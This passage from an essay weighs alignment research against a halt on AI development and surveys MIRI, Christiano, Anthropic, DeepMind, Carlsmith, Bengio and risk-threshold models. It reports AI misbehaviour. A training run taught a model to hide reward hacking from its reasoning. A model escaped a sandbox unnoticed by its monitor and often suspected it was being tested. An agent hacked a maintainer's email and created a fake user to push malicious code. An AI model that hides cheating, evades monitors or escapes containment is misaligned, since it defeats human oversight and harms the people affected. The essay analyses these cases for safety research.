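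Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the details from Google's safety report. The run was small and contributed to no released model. Over the course of training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions associated with hacking became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the training process, talk of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the decline.

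If the model hacked 100 times at the start, and the number of hacks grew by 26% as the signs of hacking did, it would have hacked silently about 11 times at the start and 46 times out of 126 at the end. Someone who read only the reasoning would have seen much less talk of cheating and concluded that the training was working, even though cheating had increased and silent cheating had roughly quadrupled.

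MIRI had predicted something like this in 2025, when it wrote that rejecting systems for dangerous thoughts during training could drive those thoughts "underground". The Google run is a measured example, which Google produced by mistake although it already knew the risk. Google could count the silent hacks only because it could also spot them in the solutions themselves. If the same mistake had occurred in a system whose shortcuts nobody could recognize, the hacks would have looked like honest work.

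Researchers who expect to learn as they go can also cite this result as support. Google found the problem in a small model, measured it against a comparison run, published the numbers and cited them as a reason not to penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. By the end of the run, the model still mentioned nearly two-thirds of its hacks. This is roughly what Shlegeris meant by catching a problem early and testing the remedy. But Google learned how to avoid destroying a source of evidence, and it still has no way to read a model's aims directly.

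### Forty minutes without writing anything down

*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports a second result, which does not come from anyone's mistake. It found that many of the properties that let people catch a misbehaving AI agent were weakening, "some faster than we anticipated". The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models before release, published the paper on December 2.

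In one test, researchers gave models mathematics problems and counted only those solved without any written working. They rated each problem by how long a strong competition student would need to solve it. The best earlier model could solve problems that would take the student about six minutes, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve ones that would take about 40, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). A model that can reason this much without writing anything down may also be able to plan something without leaving a monitor anything to read.

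In another test, the researchers told models to break out of a simulated sandbox, an enclosed environment that limits what an agent can reach. The monitor saw only the model's actions. In the weakest sandbox, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped unnoticed in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about one run in six overall. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards turned off. The monitor caught almost all the escapes that required the most complicated series of actions.

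These tests measure what models can do when asked. They do not show that a model would try to escape on its own, and the refusals suggest it would not. The researchers also found that recent models are better at leaving a specified topic out of their reasoning but struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words. Monitoring still works best where misbehavior requires long reasoning or is hard to disguise.

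In 96% of the runs of one test before its release, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. This number may matter more for premise 3. A system that suspects a test may behave differently when it believes a situation is real, like the commenter's satellite with two modes. Researchers therefore cannot assume that good behavior in their tests predicts good behavior elsewhere, even with models that cannot take over anything.

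People who favor learning as they go will answer that AISI found all this in time. Its researchers Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues had warned of the problem in May in *Loss of Oversight*, which drew on 25 expert interviews to forecast how oversight would erode. AISI then measured the problem in models that are still far from uncontrollable. In Yudkowsky's terms, this is one of the changes with an early echo that keen eyes noticed. He could reply that the companies noticed it too and went on training stronger models.

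Models are getting better at reasoning without writing, and this trend is hard to stop because it is tied to better pre-training. In November OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that this ability grows as pre-training improves, as measured by perplexity, a score for how badly a model predicts text. It concluded that as developers build more intelligent models, those models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, gathered further evidence for the link and asked all the leading laboratories to publish their figures. Lower perplexity is among the main things developers seek from pre-training, so a company could not easily avoid this side effect without giving up some of that progress.

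But partial repairs may be possible. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, took three models whose reasoning had become less informative, one of them because of training against a monitor. They added a training stage that rewarded reasoning that helped a reader better predict the model's output, and monitoring improved in all three. This training does not use a monitor's verdicts, so it avoids Google's mistake. The method improves what a model writes but does not remove its ability to solve problems without writing.

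Behavior has also improved. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reported on December 6 that OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models were far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. This is some evidence that today's models have better aims, though such evidence gets weaker as models become better at recognizing tests. A strict believer in premise 4 would reply that only behavior has improved, since a system biding its time would also stop cheating. That reply is logically sound, but if more cheating counts as a sign of danger and less cheating counts for nothing, observations can only ever raise the estimate of danger.

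### Letting AI do the research

MIRI rejects plans to use AI systems to help people finish alignment in time, such as those of OpenAI's Superalignment team and Conjecture. It regards alignment research as among the most complex work anyone could assign to an AI, and thinks it unsafe to give that work to a system that is not itself aligned.

Christiano expected AI to become useful for alignment well before it became catastrophically dangerous. Systems that can propose ideas, find flaws in them and suggest repairs would speed up every kind of research, so by the time AI doubled the pace of AI progress, it should also greatly speed up alignment. He also argued that in almost every field, checking an answer is much easier than finding one, so people could use alignment proposals they could not have invented.

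The first point helps less than it seems to, because speeding up alignment and superintelligence by the same factor doesn't change which comes first. Suppose that, at today's pace, alignment needs *A* years of work and superintelligence needs *C*. Alignment finishes first only if its speedup is more than *A*/*C* times as large as superintelligence's. If alignment takes thirty years, as Yudkowsky thought it easily could, and superintelligence takes five, alignment needs a speedup more than six times as large. If alignment takes six years, it needs one more than 20% larger. Whether premise 5 matters therefore depends largely on premise 2. Christiano accepted that speeding up both kinds of research "doesn't make the problem go away", but it does undercut the picture in which capabilities advance quickly while safety research stands still.

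It is unclear whether AI would speed up alignment research or capabilities research more. Developers train models most effectively where an automatic check can score the result. Much capabilities research can be scored this way, but nobody has an automatic check for whether a superintelligence would be safe. A company could make up for this by assigning most of its AI systems to alignment for a while, but it would fall behind its competitors.

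The Google result is a problem for Christiano's second point. An agent that takes shortcuts without mentioning them would make a poor alignment researcher, because its supervisors might accept a method that only looked sound. People would have to check the work itself, and MIRI doubts that enough experts could do so. General experience in research favors Christiano, but much of it comes from fields where bad answers eventually fail visibly.

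One critic commenting on *The Problem* gave about a 60% chance that AI systems would not scheme until some time after they dominate top human experts at almost everything. The critic put the chance that this happens and that people also have enough time to hand alignment work over to AI successfully at perhaps 35%. A contributor to the essay thought stories of this sort looked "totally wild". Neither had much basis for calculating the odds. But even the critic's hopeful estimate makes this path to safety less likely than not, although the critic saw other ways for things to turn out well.

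The plan to have AI do alignment research also requires developers to stop at the right point. A commenter on *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* thought progress could be gradual and predictable up to a system that can do research by itself, and then jump to superintelligence unless someone interrupted it. The hard part would be stopping at a system that is good enough to do the research but not yet far beyond its makers. Anyone who relies on this plan therefore needs some control over the pace of development, even if they oppose a halt.

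### Why MIRI doubts a crash program

Governments could also spend far more money on alignment. If society has hardly tried, as Christiano argued, a large program might achieve a lot. MIRI's doubts are mostly about how the program would be organized. Whoever set it up would need to pick out the few people able to reject bad ideas from the many who had strong incentives to overstate the promise of their own proposals. Those few would then have to be free to reject everything at first and answer to nobody else. Officials who had spent billions would find that hard to accept.

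This is a good argument against expecting money alone to produce a quick solution, but a poor one against funding the work, since MIRI also wants alignment research to catch up with capabilities. The shortage of trustworthy judges would also make it hard to trust the scientific consensus that MIRI wants before anyone lifts a ban.

### From "research is not enough" to "halt"

Premises 1 and 2 imply that alignment research, at its present pace, will probably not succeed in time. Premises 3, 4 and 5 rule out the obvious ways to change that, which are learning from weaker systems, testing a system's aims, and speeding up the research. Together, the five premises support the conclusion that research is not enough. Someone who holds all five in a weaker form, with "may" in place of "will", reaches the same conclusion with less confidence. The objections seriously weaken the strong forms of premises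 2 and 3 but have little effect on the weak forms.

But the five premises do not imply that AI development should halt. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky rejected simply deciding not to build AGI, though he already held all five or something very close to them. Someone who accepts them could instead conclude that developers should go more slowly, or that the situation is hopeless.

The missing premise is that governments could stop everyone for as long as the necessary understanding takes to develop, and that they are more likely to manage this than any other plan is to work. The time needed depends on premise 2. If a couple more years of testing would be enough, something milder than a worldwide halt could provide them, as Yudkowsky granted. A halt with no end date is the natural demand only for someone who thinks that alignment needs decades and that governments could enforce the halt for that long.

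Christiano was pessimistic about governments in 2022. He thought that a decision not to build powerful AI would require a kind of international cooperation that had often failed even when the stakes were clear, and the response to COVID had lowered his confidence further. But he told Yudkowsky that restricting powerful computers through ordinary politics, though it would be an unusual success, still seemed much more likely than Yudkowsky thought human survival was overall. Nine months later, Yudkowsky called for such restrictions in *TIME*.

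## Restatements that still prescribe research

In 2022, Christiano accepted much of the case for danger and still called for alignment research. Most people who restated the argument that year did the same. They traced the catastrophe they feared to a particular way of building AI and wanted other researchers to help find a safer one.

In *Without specific countermeasures* (2022), Ajeya Cotra imagined the simplest route to transformative AI, meaning AI that sets off an explosion of research and technology. A company would train one large network on many difficult tasks, from software development to novel-writing, while people scored its work. Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, thought the world could plausibly develop transformative AI within 15 to 30 years, and that this route would probably end with AI taking over. A capable model would learn that its score depends on what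 the scorers believe it did. If they caught it misbehaving and marked it down, it might become honest, or it might learn to misbehave only when nobody could catch it. Google's accidental penalty in 2026, after which a model wrote less about cheating but did not cheat less, was a small instance of this problem.

Cotra's forecast applied to companies that raced ahead and took only the obvious precautions. Better precautions might exist, and 15 years or more seemed a reasonable time to look for them. A reader who expected the search to fail could have seen the same forecast as a reason to stop AI development.

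In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), written for machine-learning researchers, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann argued that systems trained like today's could learn to deceive people for higher scores, acquire goals that carry over beyond their training, and seek power to pursue them. They mostly proposed research on each of these steps, along with work on how to keep laboratories and countries from racing. If the danger develops in steps that researchers can study separately, they may be able to interrupt it at one of them. MIRI would reply that nobody can practice on the last step, a serious attempt to take power.

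### A plan for each level of difficulty

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) appeared two weeks before the Future of Life Institute's letter. The company wrote that nobody knew how to train very powerful systems to behave well reliably, and that the results could be catastrophic. It didn't know how hard the problem would prove, so it planned for several possibilities:

| Scenario | How hard safety proves | What Anthropic would do |
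|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | Existing methods, such as training on human ratings, are already largely enough | Speed up useful applications; help with misuse and social disruption |
| Intermediate | Catastrophe is plausible, but a large scientific effort can prevent it | Find safe ways to train AI and spread them |
| Near-pessimistic | Close to unsolvable | Possibly help direct collective effort to safety research and halt AI progress meanwhile |
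| Pessimistic | Nobody can control a system broadly more capable than people | Collect the evidence and raise the alarm, so that institutions prevent dangerous AI |

Anthropic called this a portfolio approach, and it helps explain why p(doom) is a poor guide to the remedy a person will prefer. Suppose one person thinks alignment has a 70% chance of being easy and a 30% chance of being impossible. Another thinks it has a 40% chance of being easy and a 60% chance of being hard but solvable, and expects current efforts to fail in half of the hard cases. Both have a p(doom) of 30%. For the first person, research can do little except supply evidence, and the only protection is not to build the AI. For the second, more research could remove most of the risk.

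Anthropic also claimed that safety research needs frontier models, because some dangers may appear only in systems near human level and some safety methods work only on large models. If so, a halt would stop part of the safety research. The claim serves Anthropic's commercial interests, though that doesn't make it false. It was a stronger argument against a halt in March 2023, a week before OpenAI released GPT-4, than it is now, because agents that break into other companies' systems already exist, and researchers could study them for years without anyone building stronger ones.

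Anthropic warned that a pessimistic world might look like an optimistic one until very powerful systems exist, so people should assume they may be in the pessimistic one unless they have sufficient evidence otherwise. Taken literally, this puts the burden of proof on the developer, much as the October 2025 statement does. But Anthropic did not specify what evidence would be sufficient or who would judge it, and it went on training stronger models.

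There is now a fair amount of evidence against the optimistic scenario. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reports a November event in Toronto at which Hinton and Christiano described training on human ratings as a temporary band-aid. Christiano's example was a Claude agent that posted malicious code on the software site GitHub during an evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute. When a human maintainer got in its way, it hacked the maintainer's email and created a second agent that posed as a user and vouched for the code. This shows that current training is not enough. The choice between more research and a halt depends largely on whether the problem is hard or insoluble, which this evidence does not show.

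### Steps small enough to test

In April 2025, Google DeepMind published *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a plan that considered a much shorter timeline than Cotra had. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) thought it plausible that developers would build powerful AI by 2030. They saw no fundamental barrier to AI surpassing human ability, and thought AI might then speed up its own development. They wanted to prevent harms including the permanent destruction of humanity. Because time might be short, they favored methods that engineers could add quickly to existing training, even if the methods were imperfect.

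They proposed two lines of defense against a misaligned model, starting with better training. People cannot easily judge the work of a system more capable than themselves, just as most spectators could not judge a move by the Go program AlphaGo. So two copies of a model would look for flaws in each other's answers, and a human judge would decide between them. If training failed, the company would treat the model like an employee who might be a spy, restricting what it could access, recording what it did, and passing suspicious cases to more capable monitors.

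The argument from the danger to this remedy depends on an assumption that Shah and colleagues call approximate continuity. They expect no large jumps in general ability as long as compute and research effort grow fairly gradually. Engineers can then test their methods at each step and prepare for the next few. They concede that if AI jumped straight from chatbots to a system that could replace all human labor, there would very likely be a major problem that nobody had foreseen.

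But Shah and colleagues do not assume that the steps will be slow in calendar time. If engineers need four months to test and repair each new generation of AI, they can keep up when a generation takes six months to build. If automated research cuts that to one month, they fall three months further behind with every generation. Shah and colleagues suggest that AI could take on more of the safety work. Otherwise the company has to wait, which is a form of restraint. Continuity therefore gives engineers something to test, but it does not guarantee them enough time to test it.

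Shah and colleagues left superintelligence for future work. They called governance "equally if not more important" than technical methods, and noted that one incautious developer could make everyone else's restraint nearly useless. Both points favor common rules, but these were outside the paper's scope. Their summary of the plan does not specify a test result that would make Google stop.

One of Shah and colleagues' examples suggests a stricter standard. Scientists on the Manhattan Project worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and they ruled it out by theoretical analysis. Nobody can do the equivalent calculation for AI. Shah and colleagues write that researchers are far from understanding a model well enough to certify it as safe. For now, developers can argue that a model is too weak to cause severe harm, but Shah and colleagues expect that this argument may soon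 stop applying.

### Time as part of the research plan

In 2025, Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic and speaks only for himself, began a series of essays on solving alignment. The introduction, *How do we solve the alignment problem*, is as grim as MIRI's warnings. He told readers that if the effort fails badly enough, "you, personally, will be killed, or forcibly disempowered." He also saw no clear path to the political will or mechanisms needed for a halt.

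Carlsmith accepts a version of Yudkowsky's first critical try, and said in a September 2025 talk that nobody knows how hard it will be to succeed. He compared the AI to an office worker who could embezzle. Honesty helps prevent the theft, but so do security checks, the law and a good chance of getting caught. Similar limits could work on AI systems that are capable but not yet vastly better than people at everything, though they would weaken as the gap grew. Before AI systems become that much better, Carlsmith wants people to use as much safe AI labor as possible for alignment research, monitoring, computer security and similar work.

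Carlsmith's tenth essay, *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), is about how to get the time this requires. It argues that some people who oppose any restraint also admit that humanity might need it to survive, and that in those cases their position amounts to "our plan is to die." Carlsmith thinks a wise and well-coordinated civilization would delay superintelligence by at least several years.

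But he disagrees with advocates who want the safety community to give up almost all technical work and campaign for restraint. He expects the first few years of extra research to be the most valuable, because researchers would solve the easiest remaining problems first, and he doubts that countries could sustain a halt for decades. So he wants restraint to include standards for resuming development. Developers would have to show that each new stage was safe before starting it, and regulators could adjust the standards if unapproved projects elsewhere were catching up. Without such standards, researchers could make progress during a halt, but there would be no procedure for acting on it.

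He grants that someone pessimistic enough about research on present-day AI could reasonably prefer a complete halt, or Soares's plan to make people more intelligent first. But he points out that the enhanced people would probably still have to do alignment research on real AI systems eventually, and would then face the same questions about how to make progress and when to resume. His own position depends on research being able to make real progress on current kinds of AI within a few years.

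### An AI that only predicts

Bengio thinks the danger comes mainly from the way companies train AI. Models learn by imitating people and then by pleasing them, and he thinks both stages give them goals that nobody chose, such as self-preservation. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) proposes a system called Scientist AI that would explain and predict the world without trying to change it. It would help with scientific research, act as a check on other AI systems, and help people build smarter AI more safely.

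He described how this would work in a May 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice. The system would learn from much the same text as today's models, but most of it would be labeled as something a person said. A much smaller part, such as verified proofs and the outputs of computer programs, would be labeled as fact. If the system read a post claiming the Earth is flat, it would have to explain why someone might write that and separately estimate the probability that the Earth is flat. People could then ask it about facts and get its own estimate, whereas a current model may only reproduce what someone would say.

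Its first practical use would be as a guardrail. When an AI agent proposed an action, the system would estimate the chance of harm and block the action if the chance was too high. Bengio hopes to later build agents from the predictor itself, by using it to estimate which action would probably achieve a user's goal safely.

LawZero, the nonprofit that Bengio launched in 2025 to develop the idea, announced a mathematical safety argument for the predictor in July 2026 in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda*. Training never rewards the predictor for the consequences of its answers, so it has no incentive to manipulate anyone. To cause serious harm, it would have to be dishonest in a coordinated way across many answers, which training penalizes. Under the argument's stated assumptions, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor is extremely small.

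The argument covers only hidden goals in the predictor, not deliberate misuse, honest mistakes or agents that someone builds on top of it. Companies mostly want agents, and Bengio told 80,000 Hours that an agentic version might take years rather than months. Training a full-scale model from scratch would cost billions of dollars, whereas retraining an existing model is much cheaper but loses the mathematical guarantee.

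Bengio agrees with MIRI that good behavior in tests cannot establish what goals today's models have. He expects a solution sooner than MIRI does, because he thinks a safer design can reuse most of the current tools and is "not something that's going to take a decade". If he is wrong about how long it will take, his program is as short of time as any other.

### Signing a ban and funding the alternative

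Bengio wrote in *Introducing LawZero* (2025) that he was responding to evidence of deception, cheating, hacking and self-preservation in frontier models. He had signed the 2023 letter asking for a pause, and a few months after introducing LawZero he signed the call to prohibit superintelligence. Campus Technology's *New Nonprofit to Work Toward Safer, Truthful AI* (2025) puts LawZero's initial funding at nearly $30 million. LawZero's donors include the Future of Life Institute, which organized both the letter and the call, so the institute apparently saw no conflict between asking for a stop and paying for research.

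Bengio thinks technical research and political pressure support each other. If researchers can demonstrate a system that is both capable and safe, governments can require safety without fearing that their economies will fall behind. Pressure from the public and regulators would give companies a reason to adopt a safer design, which he thinks they are too busy competing to consider now. He also signed a call for a prohibition that depends on research, since nothing else could produce the scientific consensus required to lift it. He makes a narrower demand as well, that companies not use an AI they cannot trust to design the next one.

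Hinton's position is harder to classify. In May 2023 he told CNN that he had not signed the pause letter because people in China would carry on if Americans stopped. In 2025 he said companies should devote about a third of their computing power to safety research, and later that year he signed the call for a prohibition. In *Godfather of AI joins calls to slow artificial intelligence*, Wood (2026) reported in September that Hinton had joined calls for a slower pace. On October 13 he and Bengio joined about 400 scientists in calling for an international body to set containment standards for AI models that can hack, according to Constantin (2026) in *'We're creating alien beings'*.

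A week earlier, Hinton had said in an interview that AI development would not really stop, because it was too useful and profitable. 虎嗅网's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026), a Chinese account of the interview, reports that he wanted developers to prove their products safe before release, as drug companies must, and thought there might be only one or two years to prepare.

These positions are compatible if Hinton wants to forbid one kind of system and expects the rest of AI to continue. Both the prohibition and the drug-style rule put the burden of proof on the developer. But a rule about release covers much less than a prohibition on development. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while working on a benchmark for OpenAI, and requiring approval before release would probably not have prevented that. A superintelligence could also be dangerous inside the laboratory that built it.

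### If the research fails

At the Toronto event, Christiano said there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" and meaningful risks within six to twelve months. In Field's account, neither Christiano nor Hinton called for a halt there. Christiano's estimate of the danger is now close to that of people who do call for one.

A government could halt frontier training and pay for alignment research at the same time, as Bengio's position implies. People deciding what to do with their careers, and researchers whose experiments need the newest models, face more of a choice between the two. Work inside a frontier company can also help the company compete. Anthropic acknowledged in 2023 that training on human ratings, which it counts as safety research, generates economic value.

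Research-first authors differ in how clearly they say what should happen if the work fails. Anthropic said it would raise the alarm, and that a halt might be right if safety looked nearly unsolvable. Carlsmith wants governments to start "building the brakes" now, which is close to MIRI's off switch. Bengio would keep superintelligence prohibited. These fallbacks work only if someone notices the failure in time and has the power to act on it. Anthropic warned that the signs could be sudden and hard to spot.

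Many companies now have a more immediate plan, which is to move AI labor, when the critical period arrives, from building stronger models to making them safe. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Cotra about this plan in October 2025, noted that no company had committed to moving any particular fraction. A company that moved 5% could truthfully say it was following the plan.

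## How high the risk must be to justify a halt

Paul Christiano expects people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they build it without better alignment methods, yet he has joined the board of OpenAI, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Many people assume that fears like his lead to a call to stop AI if the estimated danger is high enough. In *Against Doom & Pause AI*, Gyges describes the argument for a ban as resting on the premise that advanced AI will almost certainly kill everyone. Gyges rejects the ban because AI seems to Gyges roughly as dangerous as physics or biology, perhaps somewhat more, but this reasoning works only if near-certain doom is the only good reason for a ban.

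### A rule for when to stop

A halt has a cost even if it succeeds, and it might collapse and leave the world in more danger than before. A simple rule takes both into account. A halt is better than no halt when

*q*(*p*₀ − *p*₁) > *c* + (1 − *q*)*b*

- *p*₀ is the probability of catastrophe without a halt.
- *p*₁ is the probability of catastrophe if the halt holds, including whatever happens after it ends.
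- *q* is the probability that the halt holds.
- *c* is the cost of the delay, as a share of the value of a future in which AI goes well.
- *b* is the added probability of catastrophe if the halt fails, for example because less careful developers took the lead.

The rule comes from subtracting the expected value of not trying a halt from that of trying one, where a good future is worth 1 and a catastrophe 0. Without a halt, the expected value is 1 − *p*₀. A government that tries one gets 1 − *p*₁ if it holds and 1 − *p*₀ − *b* if it fails, minus *c* in either case.

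Suppose *c* and *b* are both 0.02 and a halt has a 30% chance of holding. Someone who thinks it would cut the risk from 20% to 8% should narrowly support it, because the left-hand side is 0.3 × 0.12 = 0.036 and the right-hand side is 0.034. Someone who thinks it would cut the risk from 95% to 93% should oppose it, because the left-hand side is only 0.3 × 0.02 = 0.006. If the chance of holding drops to 25%, the person with the 20% estimate should oppose it too, because the left-hand side falls to 0.030 and the right-hand side rises to 0.035.

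With the same *c* and *b*, the rule also gives the smallest fall in risk that would make a halt worthwhile:

| Chance that the halt holds | Smallest fall in risk that justifies it |
|---|---|
| 10% | 38 percentage points |
| 25% | 14 points |
| 30% | 11.3 points |
| 50% | 6 points |
| 90% | 2.4 points |

A halt can't reduce p(doom) by more than its starting value, so a low p(doom) can be enough to rule out a halt, though a high one isn't enough to justify it. An EA Forum post, *AI pause can be the best course of action*, argues that a pause can be justified at a baseline risk of "only" 5%. With these estimates of the harm from delay and failure, even a halt that removed that whole risk would need at least a 57% chance of holding. A halt would be easier to justify if delay or failure did less harm.

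The rule suits a government deciding whether to impose a halt, but it is too strict for a campaigner. If a campaign fails and no halt begins, delay does no harm, so the campaigner should count *c* only in the case where the halt happens. This matters for MIRI, which called its own policy work very unlikely to succeed. Suppose a halt lasting decades would cut the risk from 95% to 50% and has a 5% chance of happening. Under the government's rule it clearly fails, because the expected reduction in risk is 0.0225 and the expected harm is 0.039. For the campaigner, the expected gain is 0.05 × (0.45 − 0.02), or 0.0215, and the expected harm from a failed campaign is 0.019. The gain is slightly larger, and would still be larger if *c* were almost 7% instead of 2%. A campaigner with such a low chance of success has to be fairly sure that a failed campaign does little harm.

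### How much a delay would lower the risk

Estimates of *p*₀ are common, but few people estimate how far a halt would lower the risk, and those estimates differ enormously. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) suggests that each extra year of alignment research might cut the risk from AI by about 1%. If that means one percentage point, a halt with a 30% chance of holding would have to last more than eleven years. Delay also leaves people exposed to other dangers. The paper puts the background risk at only 0.003% a year, but warns that other new technologies might be as dangerous as AI. If a superintelligence could have protected people from those technologies, the danger from them belongs in *p*₁.

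*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) reaches a far larger figure. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models a laboratory that first puts all its computing power into safety research and then develops AI at the normal speed, finishing at most a year late. Gan takes the risk of permanently losing control of AI at full speed, 75%, from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the model, the delay reduces this risk to 8%, which would justify a halt even if the halt had only a 6% chance of holding.

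The result depends on how productive safety research is, which Gan stresses nobody has measured. At the value Gan fitted to the forecasters' judgments, a laboratory using all its computing power for safety would halve the danger every 2.9 months. If the research achieved nothing, the delay would do harm, because the models already in use would keep adding risk each month.

A higher starting risk leaves more for research to remove. If research halves the rate at which catastrophe could strike, a 20% risk falls to about 11% and a 95% risk to about 78%. But people who put the risk at 95% usually do so because they think research achieves little in a few years. They would expect a short pause to accomplish almost nothing, which is why MIRI pairs its figure with a call for a halt that has no end date.

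Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, ranks plans by the political will they require. He estimates the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under the most demanding plan and 75% under Plan E, where almost nobody makes an effort. He nevertheless wants most of the work to go into Plans C and D, which depend heavily on people inside AI companies. Someone can think that strong political action would remove most of the danger and still work on something else, if they doubt that such action will happen.

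### Estimates and the remedies that go with them

| Who | Estimate | What it covers | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | Above 90% | Extinction if nobody intervenes | Worldwide halt |
| Dario Amodei | 25% | Things going "really, really badly" | Slower pace, safety research |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10–20% | Extinction | Superintelligence ban until it is safe |
| Elon Musk | Up to 20% | AI catastrophe | Six-month pause in 2023, then his own AI company |

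Amodei's, Hinton's and Musk's figures come from Axios, which also quotes Evan Hubinger of Anthropic as putting the chance of extinction within the next decade above 10%. The estimates are not quite comparable, because "really, really badly" could include disasters that people survive, and a risk over ten years is different from one with no time limit.

Even so, these estimates don't predict which remedy people support. Amodei's estimate is higher than Hinton's, but Hinton signed the call for a prohibition and Amodei runs a company that builds frontier models. Under the worked numbers, if a halt has a 30% chance of holding (*q*), the bottom of Hinton's range could never justify one, while the top could if the halt cut the risk to below 9%. Hinton didn't sign the 2023 pause letter because he thought people in China would carry on, which was a judgment about *q*. *You don't have to be an AI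 doomer to support AI safety* puts the risk over the next 15 years at 2.76% and still calls for more safety work. Under the same numbers, that risk could justify a halt only if the halt were more than 80% likely to hold.

The best recent figures for people who work on these risks come from a February 2026 survey by organizers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the field. They asked for the probability that humanity goes extinct or permanently loses power before 2100. The 59 people who agreed to share their answers gave a median of 25% and a mean of 34%. Their answers ranged from 5% to 95%, and nine were 70% or higher.

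The published results don't show how many of the 59 respondents wanted a halt. They favored advocacy and policy when asked which kinds of work most needed significantly more resources, and technical safety research came tenth of 14 options. This suggests that the median respondent trusts research less than the companies do, but advocacy can be for many things besides a halt. One respondent complained that a slowdown or moratorium should have been its own category.

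The sample is small and not neutral. People who think the risk is tiny rarely become leaders in preventing it, and a critic on the forum where the results appeared argued that the organizers had mostly invited one like-minded group. The question also covered every cause of disaster, including nuclear war and permanent dictatorship, so the answers are higher than respondents would give for AI alone.

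### Growth against extinction

An assumed cost of 2% is hard to justify. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones offers a way to estimate it. He asks when a society should use an AI that raises economic growth to 10% a year but might kill everyone.

The level of risk that would justify a halt depends mostly on how quickly extra money loses its value to people, which economists express with a number called γ. If γ is 1, doubling someone's income adds the same amount of well-being however rich they are. If γ is 2 or more, well-being can't rise above a certain level, no matter how much money someone has. Jones values a year of an average American's life at about six times what that person consumes in a year.

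Suppose the AI carries a 1% risk of extinction for each year of use. If γ is 1, the best policy is to use it for 40 years, which makes people 55 times richer and carries a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, it is best to stop after four and a half years, at a total risk of 4%. If the yearly risk is 2%, it is best never to start, even with γ at 1. Jones made up these yearly risks. A second model avoids them by asking for the largest one-time risk of extinction that would be worth taking:

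| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, half the death rate | Limitless wealth at once | Limitless wealth, half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

When γ is 2 or 3, even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk of extinction, because people are already fairly close to the most well-being that wealth can provide. Longer lives justify a much larger risk, since extinction also takes away years of life and extra years don't lose their value as quickly as extra money does.

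Each percentage in the table is also the value of *c* for a permanent halt, because it is the share of the good future that a society loses by giving up AI forever. A society loses much less from a temporary halt. Jones did not calculate how much, but it follows from the model's assumptions. If γ is 2 and AI would immediately bring limitless wealth, a delay of about eight years would mean losing 2%. If AI would also halve the death rate, a delay of just under three years would mean the same loss. So for a given loss, someone who expects AI to cure diseases can justify a much shorter halt than someone who expects it only to make people rich.

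Jones names two omissions that make the model less cautious. It leaves out the possibility that investment in safety may lower the risk, in which case it may be best to wait. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*, added pauses to the model, and after a correction to the code in August 2025, a pause was the best choice under some assumptions. Jones's model also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people. Many people think extinction is far worse, because it also prevents everything that might have come after.

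*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) puts nearly all the weight on the long-term future. It argues that even if humanity loses a galaxy for each year of delay, it could lose the whole cosmos through extinction. By its standard, rapid development is acceptable only if the risk is negligible, such as less than 0.001% per century. Jones found that giving more weight to the future pushes the acceptable risk toward zero if AI brings only wealth. But if AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises above 90%, because every later generation would live longer. This result assumes that the death rate would never improve without AI, so it is a reason not to give up AI forever but a weak argument against waiting ten years.

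Jones later used similar reasoning to support a different remedy, spending money to reduce the risk. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), he calculates that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person, more than a year's economic output per head. In most of the scenarios he tried, this justifies spending at least 1% of GDP a year, even if future generations are given no weight. The income lost in a halt is small compared with the value of even a modest fall in the risk. The more serious drawback of a halt is that people would die while waiting for advanced AI.

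### Surgery or Russian roulette

Nick Bostrom did as much as anyone to spread the fear of superintelligence, but in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) he thinks calls for an indefinite halt leave out the deaths that would happen without it. Yudkowsky and Soares say that if anyone builds it, everyone dies. Bostrom replies that one could equally say that if nobody builds it, everyone dies, since about 170,000 people die every day and a superintelligence might be able to cure aging. He compares building it to risky surgery for a fatal illness, not to Russian roulette.

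His simplest model counts only the people alive now, who have about 40 years left on average. If a superintelligence gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect to live about 1,400 years. Launching it would then raise life expectancy if the chance of it killing everyone was below 97%. If it added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

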